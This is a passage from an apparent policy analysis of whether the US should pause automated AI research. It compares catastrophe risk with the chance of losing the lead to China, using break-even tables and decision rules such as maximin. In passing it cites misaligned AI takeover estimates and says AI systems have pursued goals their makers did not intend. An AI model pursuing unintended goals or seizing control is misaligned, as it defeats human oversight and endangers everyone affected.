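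The group also notes that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. If a government can see its rival catching up and respond in time, it can give up part of its lead without risking the rest.

### Putting present benefits first

A delay would certainly postpone something, but how much it would postpone and how many people would otherwise have lived are forecasts. This weakens the case some people would make for putting the benefits and lives lost to a delay ahead of both risks, which is that those losses are certain while the risks are speculative. IFP also argues that moving computing power from automated research to customers might spread the benefits of AI more widely.

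A loss also doesn't deserve priority just because it is certain. A certain loss of $5 is better than a 10% chance of losing $1,000. If avoiding certain losses always took priority, a government could never justify spending money on a precaution.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, makes a better argument for letting AI proceed. Howell says that regulators can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new AI applications. The argument is convincing for applications whose mistakes people can survive and correct, but it gives little guidance about a loss of control that would end the learning.

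Saving lives is also a reason to restrict research, since lowering the risk of extinction by less than one percentage point would save as many people, in expectation, as die from all causes in a year. A supporter of present benefits can reply that nobody knows whether a year's restriction would achieve even that. In Bostrom's model, which counts years of life instead of lives, a quick launch can also be the better choice when waiting adds little safety.

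Large potential benefits can even be a reason to go carefully. IFP warns that if serious harm comes first, politicians under public pressure may adopt much cruder restrictions than pacing, citing a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would hold back medical uses of AI along with automated research.

### Three cases

The rule for two irreversibilities favours a one-year restriction if 60 × r × (1 − u) is greater than 5 + K, where r is the chance of detection, u is the recoverable share and K is the expected permanent loss from delay. The three cases use invented values.

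With a long lead and slow acceleration, people could probably correct a mistake (u = 0.7), and a restriction would put little at risk (K = 2). Here r might be 0.5. With a short lead and fast acceleration, u might be 0.1, and K might be 25 if China had an even chance of overtaking the US and the US would regain a lost lead only half the time. In the last case, the lead is moderately safe (K = 10), but a delay teaches nothing (r = 0).

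| Approach | Long lead, slow acceleration | Short lead, fast acceleration | Delay that teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare expected losses | Restrict, narrowly (9 against 7) | Permit, narrowly (27 against 30) | Permit (0 against 15) |
| Graver loss first | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict for good or not at all |
| Lead first | Restrict briefly | Permit and save the lead | Permit |
| Present benefits first | Permit | Permit | Permit |

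The comparison is close in both the long-lead and short-lead cases, even though they look like opposites. Fast acceleration makes the harm from AI harder to undo and a lost lead harder to regain, so it raises both sides of the comparison. Someone who learns that AI is accelerating faster than expected therefore knows that more is at stake, but not necessarily which choice is better. In the fast case, a restriction would be justified if K were 20 instead of 25.

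A fast takeoff is also a problem for anyone who wants to save the lead for later. If a government needs six months to put a restriction into effect, the takeoff may end before the government can use the months it has saved. If acceleration is slow, the government has time to wait for a better moment, but much of the harm is then recoverable anyway.

If nothing would be learned during a delay, someone who gives priority to the graver loss can defend only a permanent restriction, or a temporary one that gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger. With K at 10, a one-year restriction would be worthwhile only if their work cut the expected harm by more than a quarter.

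One argument against putting present benefits first is that a government following this rule would make the same decision whatever the evidence showed about the lead, the speed of acceleration or the chance of detecting danger.

### The break-even calculation

Comparing expected losses holds up best, so it is worth trying with figures that people have actually proposed. Let w be the harm from permanently losing the lead, as a share of the harm from catastrophe. If nothing else differs, a restriction is worthwhile as long as

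added chance of losing the lead < fall in the chance of catastrophe ÷ w

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% under careful regulation, a difference of about 35 percentage points. If losing the lead is half as bad as catastrophe (w = 0.5), the restriction is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing the lead by more than about 70 points. The 40% figure assumes that the US stays ahead of China throughout, so the restriction is clearly worthwhile on the group's own assumptions.

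Many people would put the danger far lower. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These estimates indicate the disagreement with the 75% only roughly, because the forecasters and researchers weren't asked about a full-speed takeoff. In an illustrative low case, where a restriction lowered the risk from 5% to 3%, the break-even would be only 4 points. In a middle case, the risk would fall from 25% to 13%, roughly the same proportion as in the AI Futures Project's figures.

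The value of the lead is equally open to dispute. Someone who expects permanent domination by a foreign state might consider losing the lead nearly as bad as catastrophe, while someone who expects a period of economic disadvantage might put w at a tenth or less. The table gives the largest acceptable increase in the chance of losing the lead, in percentage points. "Any" means the restriction is worthwhile even if it makes losing the lead certain.

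| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Lead a tenth as important | Half as important | Equally important |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 75% to 40% | Any | 70 | 35 |
| From 25% to 13% | Any | 24 | 12 |
| From 5% to 3% | 20 | 4 | 2 |

Greenblatt (2025) gives a wider range of risk, from 75% if almost nobody makes an effort to 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work. If w were 0.5, a fall of 68 points would justify accepting the certain loss of the lead. But a lead of several months can't give any country ten years of safety work, so the 68-point fall shows the value of an agreement and can't justify acting alone.

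### Which inputs matter

The calculation uses only the fall in risk, so the starting level makes no difference. A restriction that lowers the risk from 75% to 73% has the same 4-point break-even as one that lowers it from 5% to 3%. People who argue about whether the risk is 5% or 75% may therefore be arguing about the wrong number, although a larger risk leaves more room for improvement. Amodei makes a related point when he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build it.

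The next table keeps w at 0.5 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 75% to 40% | 25% to 13% | 5% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 70 | 24 | 4 |
| Restriction achieves half the expected fall in risk | 35 | 12 | 2 |
| Losing the lead brings back the full-speed risk, and matters in itself only if there is no catastrophe | 74 | 24 | 4 |
| Delay causes as many deaths as now occur in a year | 68 | 22 | 2.5 |
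| All of AI's benefits arrive a year late | 64 | 18 | Never worthwhile |

The restriction's effectiveness matters most. If the restriction achieves half as much, the acceptable risk to the lead also halves. It also halves if companies could get half of the protection without delay, for example by moving computing power from customers to safety research.

The basic calculation overstates the harm of losing a lead because it counts that harm in full even when a catastrophe follows. It also ignores the possibility that a reckless rival in the lead would bring the danger back, which understates the harm. Correcting both errors leaves the break-even point almost unchanged.

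Estimating the simple loss from delay requires a further assumption, because Gan reports customers' losses separately and doesn't convert them into an equivalent risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI will bring a constant annual benefit forever, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. At a discount rate of 3%, a one-year delay reduces the value of that benefit by 2.9%, which is equivalent to adding 2.9 points to the chance of catastrophe. This is small compared with a 35-point fall in risk, but larger than the 2-point fall in the low case. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% lowers the break-even in the high case only from 68 to 60 points.

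The 2.9-point figure is probably too high. A catastrophe would destroy what people already have as well as what AI would have given them. If the two were worth the same, the break-even would be about 1.5 points, or about 1 point in the low case. A restriction on automated research alone would also postpone only some of the benefits. Even so, ordinary delay is a serious consideration for anyone who expects a restriction to reduce the risk by only a point or two, though it hardly matters if the expected reduction is 20 or 30 points.

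The length of the restriction matters too. In Gan's version of the high case, each month adds about three points of safety, so with w at 0.5 another month is worthwhile if it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than six points. The first months of a restriction probably raise it by much less than that, since a rival needs time to catch up. The last months before the rival draws level could raise it by far more. A four-month restriction may therefore be justified even if a twelve-month one is not.

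### When the probabilities are too uncertain

A one-year halt might raise the chance that the US permanently loses its lead by 50 percentage points if no lost lead can be regained, but by only 10 points if the US could regain four out of five lost leads. Both numbers are guesses, but comparing them with the nine combinations in the first break-even table shows where better evidence is needed.

A restriction is worthwhile at both 10 and 50 points in three combinations. In two of them, it lowers the risk by 35 points and keeping the lead is at most half as important as avoiding catastrophe. In the third, it lowers the risk by 12 points and the lead is a tenth as important. The restriction fails at both numbers in two other combinations, because it lowers the risk by only 2 points and the lead is at least half as important. In the remaining four, the break-even lies between 10 and 50 points,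 so the choice depends on whether the US could regain a lost lead. The AI Futures Project's figures fall in this last group if losing the lead is considered as bad as catastrophe.

People also disagree about whether estimates of catastrophic risk should play any role in policy. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers critics who say that human extinction by AI is too unlike anything in history for anyone to estimate its probability. Tokson suggests breaking the scenario into parts that have precedents. Machines have surpassed people in narrow fields, AI systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and capable species have driven weaker ones extinct. One can estimate the probability of each part and multiply them.

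This shows that the estimates can have some basis, but it doesn't make them precise. If each of three probabilities could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, their product could be anywhere from about 3% to 73%, which is almost the whole range between the low case and the high one. The product is also only an estimate of the danger, while the calculation requires an estimate of how much a restriction would reduce it.

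When the probabilities are unreliable, Tokson would therefore use the maximin rule instead, under which a government picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson thinks this favours regulation of AI, and describes California's vetoed SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction. The rule suits cheap safety requirements like the bill's. The philosopher John Rawls thought it most appropriate when people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and few companies would gain much by skipping basic tests.

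Maximin is much less useful for deciding whether to halt automated AI research. If a rival may cause the catastrophe anyway, both policies have the same worst outcome, and a government can't use the rule to choose between them. It could prefer the policy that makes the worst outcome less likely, but then it needs the probabilities again. The people who would lose medical treatment or national security during a halt also care a great deal about those losses. A government in one of the four unsettled combinations therefore can't use maximin to avoid asking whether a lost lead is permanent.
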